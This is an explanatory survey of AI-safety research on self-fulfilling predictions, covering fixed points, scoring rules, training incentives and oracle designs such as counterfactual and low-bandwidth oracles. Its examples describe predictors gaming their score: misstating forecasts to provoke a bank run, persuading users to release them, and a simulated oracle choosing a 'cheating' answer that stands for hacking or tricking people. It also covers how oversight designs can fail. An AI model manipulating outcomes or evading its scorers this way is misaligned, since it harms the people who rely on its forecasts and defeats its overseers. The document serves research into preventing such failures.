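# Self-fulfilling predictions and the choice of fixed points in predictive AI models

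## How a prediction can make itself true, and why that is a danger

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that comes true because people act on it. Economists and sociologists have long studied such forecasts, and AI safety researchers have taken up the subject in the past decade. They are concerned with predictors, AI systems that only forecast what observers are likely to see. If people use a predictor's answers, those answers affect the world, even though a system that only answers questions looks safe. Several different answers to the same question may each come true if given.

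*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a share price. Someone trains a model on past market data and news articles, asks it for the price of a stock one year ahead, and trades on the reply. If the model predicts a decline and enough people trust it, they sell, and their selling causes the decline. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the paper, had made the same point in an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They added the opposite case, in which a forecast of a rise brings in buyers and the price rises, so either forecast would have turned out right. People now take AI forecasts seriously enough to make this a practical problem. An AI system has won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence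 now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes start-ups whose founders already trade shares and prediction-market contracts on their systems' forecasts.

### Reaction functions and fixed points

Let p be the announced probability that the share price will fall, and let the reaction function f(p) be the probability of a fall once p is announced. A fixed point is a prediction that is correct once announced, so that f(p) = p. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is constant, and the only fixed point is the ordinary correct forecast.

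When people react to a forecast, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose that an announcement of 50% or less leaves most shareholders calm, and the chance of a fall is then 30%. An announcement of 60% or more sets off enough selling to make the chance 80%, and between the two announcements the chance rises in a straight line. Then f(0.3) = 0.3 and f(0.8) = 0.8, so both 30% and 80% are correct forecasts. A forecast of 55% is also correct, but it is unstable. An announcement of 56% produces a 60% chance of a fall, and a forecaster who then corrects the announcement to 60% produces an 80% chance. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed while her investors listen to the answer. A reply of 10% makes 10% true, and a reply of 90% makes 90% true. A reply of 80% is also correct, but unstable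 in the same way.

People's reactions can also make a prediction false. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that announces the fastest route home from a concert. Drivers crowd onto that route, and it stops being the fastest. Even then, a correct forecast exists if it is a probability and people's reactions change smoothly with it. If f(p) is the probability of an event after a forecast of p is announced, then f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the line f(p) = p, ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere. The forecast at that point is correct. If the reaction jumps, the graph can skip over the line, and then no forecast is correct.

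Social scientists once disagreed about whether a public prediction could be correct. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it could not, and the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. As Heitzig recounts, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered the sceptics in 1954 using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The argument about the graph is the simplest case of that theorem. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later brought the problem into AI safety with their work on oracles, which are AI systems restricted to answering questions. Their counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody has read its answer. The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues on machine-learning models that change the data they will later be applied to. It echoes "performative utterance", the philosophical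 term for a sentence such as "I apologise" that does something rather than describing something.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Which fixed point a predictor would announce depends on how its developers score it. A common choice for yes-or-no events is the quadratic score, which gives a forecaster who says p a score of 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Saying 70% scores 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.79. Exaggerating to 90% scores 0.99 or 0.19, which lowers the expected score to 0.75, and claiming certainty lowers it to 0.70. Any forecast other than 70% has a lower expected score. The quadratic score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only reporting one's true beliefs maximizes the expected score, provided that the forecast does not affect the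 outcome.

The proviso matters, and a little algebra shows why. If the true probability is q, the expected quadratic score is

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first penalty is for error, and the second is for the uncertainty of the event itself, which a weather forecaster cannot change. But when people react to the forecast, q becomes f(p), so the choice of p affects both penalties. At a fixed point the error is zero and only the uncertainty remains, so the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p). In the stock example, a forecast of 30% scores 0.79 on average and a forecast of 80% scores 0.84. A predictor that maximises its expected score will announce 80%, which makes the fall likely, only because an event with an 80% chance is less uncertain than one with a 30% chance.

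Researchers on performative prediction call a prediction performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score, taking into account its own effect on the outcome. They call it performatively stable if it has the highest expected score holding fixed the outcome probabilities it produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a prediction is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. In the example, 30%, 55% and 80% are all stable, but only 80% is optimal. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, neither property implies the other in general, and with many reaction functions the best-scoring prediction is not a fixed point.

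### Language models as predictors

In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the internet. Hubinger and colleagues propose treating such a model as a predictor of the world. They start from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and others, in which a model predicts what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write things, websites publish them, and a program collects and filters the pages. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts the text well needs some representation of the world that produced it.

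Conditioning a predictive model means giving it observations, for example in a prompt, so that it predicts what would follow if they were real. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the observations, then predicts what else one would see in those states. This inference can run backwards in time. For example, if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. A user can condition only on observations, not on facts. They can include a report of a claimed solution to a problem in the prompt, but they cannot stipulate that the solution works.

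Small changes to the observations can change a model's output considerably. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, continued the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" with an essay on why there is no single solution. When the prompt also identified the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote the opening of a report promising a full solution. We can't tell from the output whether this was the model's best attempt or only the kind of claim found in such a report.

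Predictive models are attractive because they could do useful work without being agents. An agent pursues goals in the world, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced agent has the right goals. A predictor that anticipates what good human researchers would write could supply research with no goal beyond accurate prediction. The authors also think that prediction is easier to instil by training than most other objectives because it is simple. They require the predictor to be myopic, meaning that its objective covers only the accuracy of its present prediction, not of later ones. A myopic predictor would not, for instance, turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its later predictions. Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem for the proposal because myopia does not rule them out.

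### How a predictor could come to steer

A language model predicts a world that contains other predictive models and people who read their output. Suppose a user asks for the research that scientists will publish next year. Those scientists will have consulted AI systems, perhaps including the one that is answering. To predict their work, the model has to predict the output of those systems, which are also predicting a world that contains predictors. The model's own output can affect that world directly, through its readers, or indirectly, when other AI systems predict that output and people act on what those systems produce.

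Training on historical text does not determine whether a model will take its own influence into account. The text existed before the model predicted anything, so the model's outputs never altered what came next, and training never rewarded allowing for such effects. Training never penalised it either, because the data contain no case in which a prediction should have changed the world but didn't. Two models could therefore have identical scores on every training example and behave differently the first time somebody acts on their predictions. One might be what Hudson and Treutlein call consequence-blind, ignoring every effect of its prediction when choosing it, while the other might count those effects. Hubinger and colleagues mention two features of the training text that could favour the second kind of model. People often reason there about how their own forecasts will affect events, and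 some of the text may reflect the influence of a close predecessor of the model.

A second ambiguity is whether the model reports its probabilities honestly or reports whatever maximises its expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, the two policies give the same forecasts as long as forecasts have no effect, so training on the past cannot distinguish them. They differ in a case like the stock example, with one fixed point at 80% and another at 30%. The maximiser announces 80%, while an honest reporter has no preference between the two. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honesty, because it is simpler. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the maximiser needs a further calculation that makes no difference in training. This is somewhat reassuring, but something else must determine which fixed point an honest reporter would choose, and nobody knows what that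 would be.

If a model reasons about predictors that predict each other, it may cut the recursion short, either by assuming a prior distribution over what predictors will say or by following the chain only to a certain depth. Hubinger and colleagues do not consider this necessarily dangerous, but they worry that no one can say which prior the model would use or what predictions would result. They are more concerned that the model might instead solve for a fixed point, an output that remains true after everyone has reacted to it. Finding an exact fixed point is computationally hard, but approximating one as closely as possible raises the same issues.

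Even a myopic model that maximises accuracy does best with a fixed point that is stable and likely, where so many causes push towards the outcome once the prediction is out that hardly anything could prevent it. A prediction that is slightly wrong, and so not an exact fixed point, may still score well if it shifts events to where they are easier to predict. A long document that engineers or officials will read and use can affect events in many more ways than a single probability can, so it presumably gives the model many more outcomes to choose among. A prediction selected in this way need not match anything the model would otherwise have expected, so it might not even be useful to the person who asked.

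A predictor that is not myopic could influence the world in even more ways. Hudson and Treutlein consider one that maximises its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive. It would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions, and could give worse answers now to bring that about. A predictor that minimises its total error would gain if people stopped asking it questions.

### Why predictable worlds may be bad ones

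Hubinger and colleagues first object to the steering itself, because the model would be selecting among futures by a standard that nobody chose for human benefit, and in a way that people do not understand. A predictable future is not necessarily a good one. Hubinger and colleagues note that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones, and Hudson and Treutlein add the example of worlds controlled by a hostile superintelligence. A share-price forecast could not bring about such outcomes, and a model would need a great deal of influence over its readers to come close. But the pressure towards predictability would exist well short of these extremes, because rigid routines and narrow choices also make people easier to forecast.

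Readers are only a partial safeguard. If a predictor reports that a plan will end in disaster, people drop the plan, so the forecast of disaster is not a fixed point. But people have no reason to prevent a future that looks good to them, and they are poor judges of complex and unfamiliar futures. A predictor that searches for fixed points is therefore in effect searching for predictable futures that also look good. Hudson and Treutlein think the pressure toward appealing forecasts has a limit, because once a forecast looks good enough for people to go along with it, the predictor may gain nothing by making it more appealing. This weakens the fear of ever more seductive forecasts, but it does less to address the original worry, since a future can look acceptable and still be bad.

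People can also have good reason to help bring about a predicted outcome that they can all see is bad. Shareholders as a group would rather see the share price rise, but any one of them who hears a trusted forecast of a fall is better off selling. When they all sell, the price falls.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that fixing this by rewarding the predictor for choosing the best available fixed point would require someone to specify which outcomes are good and train the system to produce them. That would mean building an agent, with all the difficulties that led people to prefer a predictor.

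The argument does not assume that models will in general maximise predictive accuracy, only that this is "a plausible thing for models to do" and dangerous if it happens. It is based on what such a model would have an incentive to do, not on observed behaviour. On this view, a model maximising some other, unknown quantity would be even more dangerous, so doubts about accuracy as the goal are not in themselves reassuring.

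Heitzig sees a somewhat different danger, in how an oracle chooses among answers that would all come true. The influence of its answers is not a defect, since people consult an oracle to learn something and act on it. But a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to choose, and might develop hidden goals as a result, such as a preference for worlds that are easy to predict. The founder who asked about her start-up could be told 10%, 80% or 90%, and each would be accurate. Her question doesn't specify how to choose among them, yet the oracle's choice helps determine whether her company succeeds.

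## Which prediction a predictor trained for accuracy would choose

In the stock example, a predictor that maximised its expected score would announce the most certain of the three fixed points. But *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a predictor, if it understood its own influence, would usually score best by announcing a prediction that is not a fixed point, and so would misstate its own beliefs.

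The paper uses a rescaled quadratic score, equal to twice the earlier version minus one, which ranks forecasts in the same order. At a fixed point with forecast p, the expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p is 50% and rises to 1 when p is 0% or 100%. Under other strictly proper rules, a fixed point between two others also always scores less than at least one of them.

### The bank-run example

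Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster can expect the following.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
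|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score the same, but announcing a 100% chance of a run scores higher than any other forecast. A forecaster that maximises its score would therefore make the bank almost certain to fail, although a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe. The logarithmic score, which developers use to pre-train language models, penalises misplaced certainty without limit, but the best forecast under it is still about 97%, which makes the actual chance of a run about 94%.

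### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually dishonest

The explanation lies in how the expected score changes as the forecaster adjusts the announcement. For the quadratic score, the rate of change is

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the rate at which the actual probability moves with the announcement. The accuracy term, 4(f(p) − p), pulls the announcement towards the actual probability. The influence term, (4p − 2)f′(p), pushes it in whichever direction makes the outcome easier to predict.

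At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, but the influence term usually isn't. Suppose the newspaper's system announces a 91% chance of a run instead of the honest 90%. The actual chance rises to about 90.6%, so the announcement is off by about 0.4 percentage points. Because the penalty depends on the square of the error, this lowers the score by only 0.00003. The run has also become slightly more certain, which raises the score by about 0.01, more than 300 times as much. The forecaster can keep raising its score by moving further from the honest prediction, until the two terms balance or the announcement reaches 0% or 100%.

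Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast between those limits can be the best only if it is exactly 50% or if the reaction function is flat at that point. The reaction was flat in the earlier stock example, where every forecast of 60% or more produced the same 80% chance of a fall, so exaggerating did not improve the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a broad class of distributions, the probability is zero that a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is also the best-scoring forecast. But the theorem's assumptions exclude flat stretches, which would occur if people responded only when a forecast crossed some threshold. Honest forecasts may therefore score best more often in practice than the theorem suggests.

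A predictor trained for accuracy can prefer an incorrect forecast even when only one forecast is correct. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function that has this forecast as its only fixed point but gives a higher score to another forecast. They start with a world in which every forecast comes true exactly, so some more extreme forecast scores higher than the chosen one. They then weaken the forecaster's influence slightly, so that only the chosen forecast is exactly right, but the extreme one is close enough to still score higher. With f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, for instance, the only correct forecast is 60%, which scores 0.52. Announcing 100% makes the event 96% likely and scores 0.92. Users who ask only questions with a single, harmless correct answer could therefore still get a different answer.

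### How large the errors could be

The error depends on how strongly people react. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, it cannot exceed the steepest slope of f multiplied by the distance between the announcement and 50%. Suppose that every ten-point change in the announcement moves the actual probability by 2.5 points, and that the only honest forecast is 70%. The best-scoring announcement is then 80%, which makes the actual probability 72.5%. The error is 7.5 points, the maximum the bound allows. Announcing 80% instead of 70% raises the forecaster's score only from 0.58 to 0.59, so an imperfectly trained predictor might not find the higher-scoring announcement.

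Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them, abandoning the rest after two minutes of computation each. On average, the announced probabilities were 0.100 from the actual ones and 0.152 from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1. Half of the errors were below 0.076. Random functions of this kind give forecasts considerable influence, so the averages don't measure how inaccurate real forecasts would be.

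### Changing the scoring rule

A scoring rule can reduce the problem if its penalty for error is large compared with its reward for a more certain outcome. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues build such a rule from an exponential function. It keeps the error below any chosen limit if the developer knows the maximum strength of people's reactions.

The drawback of the exponential rule is that its stakes are extremely uneven. Suppose the actual probability can move by as much as the announcement does, and the developer wants errors of no more than five percentage points. The rule then penalises the same misstatement about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. A model trained under this rule might learn to forecast well at high probabilities and badly at low ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has stakes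 that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

A forecaster made nearly honest in this way would still favour some fixed points over others. The exponential rule favours whichever fixed point makes the scored event most likely. In the bank example, it favours a 90% chance of a run if the scored event is a run, and a 10% chance of a run if the scored event is no run.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given strength. Different honest forecasts can then earn the same score, so a forecaster can shift its announcement from one such forecast towards another with little loss of score. The proof constructs a reaction function in which this shift moves the actual probabilities in a direction that raises the score. This is impossible with two outcomes, because the probability can only go up or down.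 Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* had earlier given a simple class of rules that avoid rewarding manipulation, but only for two outcomes and particular forms of reaction.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes scoring the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the probabilities that the forecast produces. The gap is zero at every fixed point, so the forecaster gains nothing by choosing one that makes the outcome more certain. The gap is hard to estimate in practice. With squared error as the measure, an unbiased estimate requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, but a forecast of whether a particular bank will suffer a run in a particular week has only one outcome.

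### What training would produce

All of this assumes a forecaster that accounts for its influence on the outcome. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, need not produce one. The training program calculates how small changes to the network would alter its score, then adjusts the network to improve the score. When the program scores a prediction against an outcome that has already occurred, it treats the outcome as a fixed number. The influence term therefore drops out of the calculation, and on average only the accuracy term remains. Researchers call this a stop-gradient on the outcome.

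Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this kind of learning can settle only at fixed points, and that the starting point affects which one it reaches. Suppose the newspaper's system first announces a 50% chance of a run. The actual chance is then 47.6%, so training lowers the announcement, and repeated corrections bring it down to 10%. If the system starts at 70%, the actual chance is 71.8%, and training raises the announcement to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson consider such a predictor safer than one that maximises its score, because it reports its actual estimates and does not select a fixed point to serve a goal. But a starting prediction that is too high can still lead to a bank run.

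A prediction market's forecast also ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small effect on it, because traders then do best by being accurate.

Learning may also fail to settle on a prediction. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% leads to extra care and proves too high, while a prediction of 20% leads to no extra care and proves too low. Gradient descent therefore keeps moving the prediction back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its score would announce exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% would die.

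Policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, can bring the influence term back. The training program has the model try different announcements and makes those that score well more frequent, whether they scored well by being accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. With enough exploration, the newspaper's system would learn to announce that a run is certain.

Selection among models can have the same effect, even if each model learns by gradient descent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best honest prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to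 exploit this. Adding population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, often produced programs that made the false prediction. Because the benefit came in later rounds, the experiment shows a failure of myopia rather than a choice between fixed points, but it does show that selection can reward behavior that gradient descent alone does not.

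Hudson identifies four ways in which a predictor could come to seek influence even if nobody trains it to do so:

- The model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score, either by design or because it has learned to search.
- Something other than gradient descent may select among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- A model trained only on historical data may generalise badly once its predictions start to affect outcomes.
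- Developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

Bad generalisation is the hardest of these to rule out with the stop-gradient argument. The argument describes what training rewards, and Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a model may pursue a different objective in new situations.

### Whether a predictor has to recognise itself

AI safety researchers debated this kind of generalisation online in 2019, in a discussion of the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine from a story by the researcher Abram Demski. One participant argued that the machine would probably be a "dualist". Its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat this device like any other object and not identify it as itself. On this view, the machine could not choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have, because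 it would not know its answer while still working it out.

Critics replied that training favours simple models. A machine that has to predict its own behaviour would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself, and it would then in effect recognise itself. The defender answered that training data usually contain little about the model being trained, and that a machine could model itself easily without recognising itself. Another critic pointed out that training could favour models that find fixed points if developers score predictions against what happens after the model makes them. The defender had in mind a model trained on a fixed set of past data, so much of this disagreement was about the method of training.

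The defender then described other risks in a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. Suppose a predictor believes that another machine's forecasts always come true, and it predicts the future by revising a story until it is plausible. If the other machine's forecast turns out wrong in the story, the predictor corrects it. People in the story then act differently, which requires further corrections, and the process stops only when the forecast and the events agree. Operators can also reach a fixed point by asking the same question repeatedly, with each answer accounting for people's reaction to the last, until the answer stops changing.

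A predictor can therefore reach a fixed point without recognising itself, but it will not necessarily choose the most predictable one. Repeated questioning does not make it favour more predictable fixed points, but searching for the single most plausible story might, because any one story is more probable when events are more certain.

### How far this fits present language models

Pre-training a language model on existing text resembles the stop-gradient case, since it does not reward influence. Developers then train current models heavily by reinforcement learning, which can reward influence if the model's outputs affect the events that determine its reward. Training on forecasting questions with settled answers does not reward influence, whatever the algorithm, because the forecasts cannot change the answers. The risk is greater if developers publish a model's forecasts, wait for the events,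 and then use the scores to train the model or choose which version to keep.

Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the model's answers determine its reward. The model might still predict text, but as if conditioned on a fact such as the writer being helpful. Or it might have become an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very hard to tell which had happened.

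Training might turn a predictive model into an agent in two ways. The model could start choosing its own outputs with the machinery it uses to predict goal-directed people. Or training could give the model a simple goal because that is easier to encode than a complicated condition on what to predict. Developers can penalise the model for moving too far from its pre-trained behaviour, which in theory makes the training equivalent to updating a predictor on new evidence. In practice, models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on a narrow range of answers, which departs from the theory. If a model has become an agent, it may be pursuing something other than accuracy, so we may not be able to use the mathematics of scoring rules to work out what it will forecast.

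The case that language models would steer events through their forecasts still rests on theory and on small experiments like that of Krueger and colleagues. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether language models bias their forecasts towards outcomes they can cause. The closest studies address other questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how models changed people's beliefs and decisions about public policy, finance and health, but not whether models adjust forecasts to make them come true. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) tested whether betting incentives helped models predict how other models would answer questions. Accuracy was 81.5% with the incentives and 79.1% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

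## Asking about worlds that the prediction cannot affect

A predictor has nothing to gain from influencing events if its score never depends on those its answer could affect. The oldest remedy for self-fulfilling predictions meets this condition by occasionally hiding the answer and scoring the predictor only on those occasions. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed this remedy in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) to guard against a greater danger than biased forecasts. They assumed an oracle of unlimited intelligence that could write a message persuading its users to release it, and asked how people could still get useful answers from it.

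### The counterfactual oracle

Suppose a user asks the oracle for a company's share price in three months. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. Perhaps one time in a hundred, nobody reads the answer, and an automated system stores it, waits three months and scores it against the actual price. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this second case an erasure.

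The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the actual price, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased, so only those cases matter when it chooses an answer. An unread answer cannot affect the price, so the best answer is the price the oracle expects if nobody sees its forecast. The oracle would gain nothing from a message that persuaded users to release it, because the reward is already zero by the time they read it.

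*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram, with arrows for cause and effect. Manipulation can increase the reward only if arrows lead from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward. The second arrow is missing when people read the answer, because the reward is then fixed, and the first is missing when nobody reads it.

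The design also has an advantage over training on historical text, which does not determine how a model will behave once people act on its predictions. Any question might be scored, and the draw that decides this comes after the oracle has answered, so the scored questions are a fair sample of the questions people ask.

The oracle learns slowly because it gets feedback only from answers that nobody could use. The operators also need a way to find the correct answer after each erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment even when they haven't seen the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model of the world that the oracle uses to choose its answer. The operators then don't have to hide any real answers, but they depend on that model being accurate.

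Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the original design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the only forecast that would have been correct once published was 10.5. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies earned when its forecasts were hidden, but its public forecasts remained wrong.

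### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People read every answer it gives, but it can only choose from a short list, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. It avoids the escape problem if no item on the list could persuade anyone to release it. It can also handle questions that require human judgment. For example, to find the most promising research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

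A short list limits how much information the oracle can give, but even naming a single share can be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They also warn against splitting a long answer between several oracles. If five bits are safe and an answer needs ten, two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, unless the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

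### Four oracles compared

Armstrong later compared the designs in a simulation. Each oracle repeatedly predicted a number between −5 and 5, and its loss was the square of its error. The average result depended on the prediction, with fixed points at −2 and 4. Results varied randomly around the average, much more at 4 than at −2, so even a correct prediction had an expected loss of 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. Armstrong also included a "cheating" answer at 2.5, which had zero loss and represented hacking the system or tricking the people.

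| Oracle | Answer it settled on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Aware, with 11 possible answers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| Aware, with 101 possible answers | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0, leaving out random variation |

The unaware oracle predicted the average of all the results it had seen. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 predictions each, it usually ended at 4, the fixed point with the larger loss, because errors shrink near 4 and grow near −2. In the other runs, it drifted down to the lowest number allowed and stayed there. Like the stop-gradient predictors, it did not favor predictable outcomes, but it still did badly.

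The next two oracles tried every available answer and then kept to the one with the lowest average loss. The first could answer only in whole numbers and could not find the cheat. The second could answer in steps of a tenth, and it found the cheat and used it from then on. It did not choose −2.5, the honest answer with the lowest loss (0.25). That answer was not a fixed point either, since announcing it produced −3.

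For the counterfactual oracle, each turn had a 10% chance of erasure, in which case the program sent out a zero instead of the oracle's prediction, and the average result was 1. The oracle learned only from these turns and soon settled on 1, the correct answer when its prediction was hidden. Cheating did not help, because a cheating answer had no effect on the results of those turns. But on the other turns the program announced 1, and by Armstrong's formula the average result was then 2.

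### Objections to hiding the answer

The design needs a scorer that the oracle cannot corrupt. Critics argued that this only shifts the problem to the scorer, which must resist manipulation by a superintelligence without anyone being allowed to look at the answer. Defenders replied that the scorer can be very simple, such as a program that measures the distance between two numbers. The oracle must also be myopic, because if it cared about the rewards of later copies of itself, it could use an unscored answer to help them.

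Hudson and Treutlein point out that operators who lose an answer to an erasure are likely to ask again in different words. Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of being erased. After one erasure, the second answer has a 99% chance of being read, and it will probably resemble the first. The scorer then compares the hidden answer with a world that has reacted to a very similar one, so manipulation is rewarded again. Armstrong and O'Rorke's rule is never to repeat a question after an erasure. To follow it, operators must do without an answer even when the question is urgent, and must recognise when a new question is a reworded version of the old one.

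Separate organisations can cause the same problem without repeating anything. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. Suppose the chance of a price rise is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p when one company publishes a forecast of p and the other's forecast stays hidden. If the second oracle's forecast were 0%, the first should forecast 20%. The second should then forecast 32%, the first 39.2%, the second 43.5%, and so on towards the fixed point of 50%, where both are correct. The forecasts converge on this point even though neither oracle tries to influence anyone.

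This example has only one fixed point, but in the earlier bank-run example, the same back-and-forth would lead to a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, depending on where it started. The companies could avoid this by using one shared random draw to hide both answers at once, but every organisation with an influential oracle would have to take part.

Hudson and Treutlein suggest asking the oracle what would happen if a much simpler forecaster, with fixed probabilities, took its place. If one asked instead about a world where the oracle did not exist, people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle to get one. In the bank-run example, one could ask for the chance of a run if the newspaper had announced 50%, and the answer would be 47.6%. This question has a single answer and concerns a world close to our own, but the answer depends on the substitute forecast. A substitute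 of 70% would give 71.8%.

### Whether the answer is about the right world

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes a situation its reader is no longer in, because anyone who asks what will happen "if I never learn this answer" makes that condition false by reading the reply. In Heitzig's example of the founder and her start-up, the chance of success is 40% if she and her investors hear nothing, so "40%" is the correct answer. Once they hear it, the chance drops to about 31%.

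How much this objection matters depends on why the person is asking. When people ask an oracle about dangers, they want to know what will happen if nobody is warned, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the point that a useful warning should turn out to be false. The hidden case is also similar to the real one when people react only weakly to forecasts. The objection is strongest for someone like the founder, who needs to plan for what will happen after everyone has heard the forecast.

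*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals, for the probability of an event on the assumption that someone immediately deletes its output. This can fail if the assumption contradicts what the system has learned. The probability of an event B given an assumption A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so if A is impossible, the calculation divides by zero and no answer is ruled out. The system could then choose its answer freely, which the question was meant to prevent. As a precaution, a second copy of the system would judge whether showing people the answer could cause harm.

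*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later work on the same system, instead proposes asking how likely the event would be if the system answered q, for many values of q. These questions take the reader's reaction into account, so Heitzig's objection does not apply to them, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering them accurately is still an open problem.

### Telling a language model that nobody will read its answer

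A language model trained on existing text has never had its answers hidden and scored. Hubinger and colleagues consider whether users could get the same effect by conditioning the model on observations from a world in which people ignore its output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so these observations may lead the model to predict a world where something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, one that hides its real goals. The user would then read the model's prediction of what that AI would write.

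They prefer a version closer to the counterfactual oracle. The users publicly commit to drawing a random number and ignoring the model's output if a certain number comes up. They then condition the model on a report that this number came up. The commitment makes it unsurprising that people ignored the output. A deceptive AI could not influence a truly random draw, but it could fake the report, which is all the model receives.

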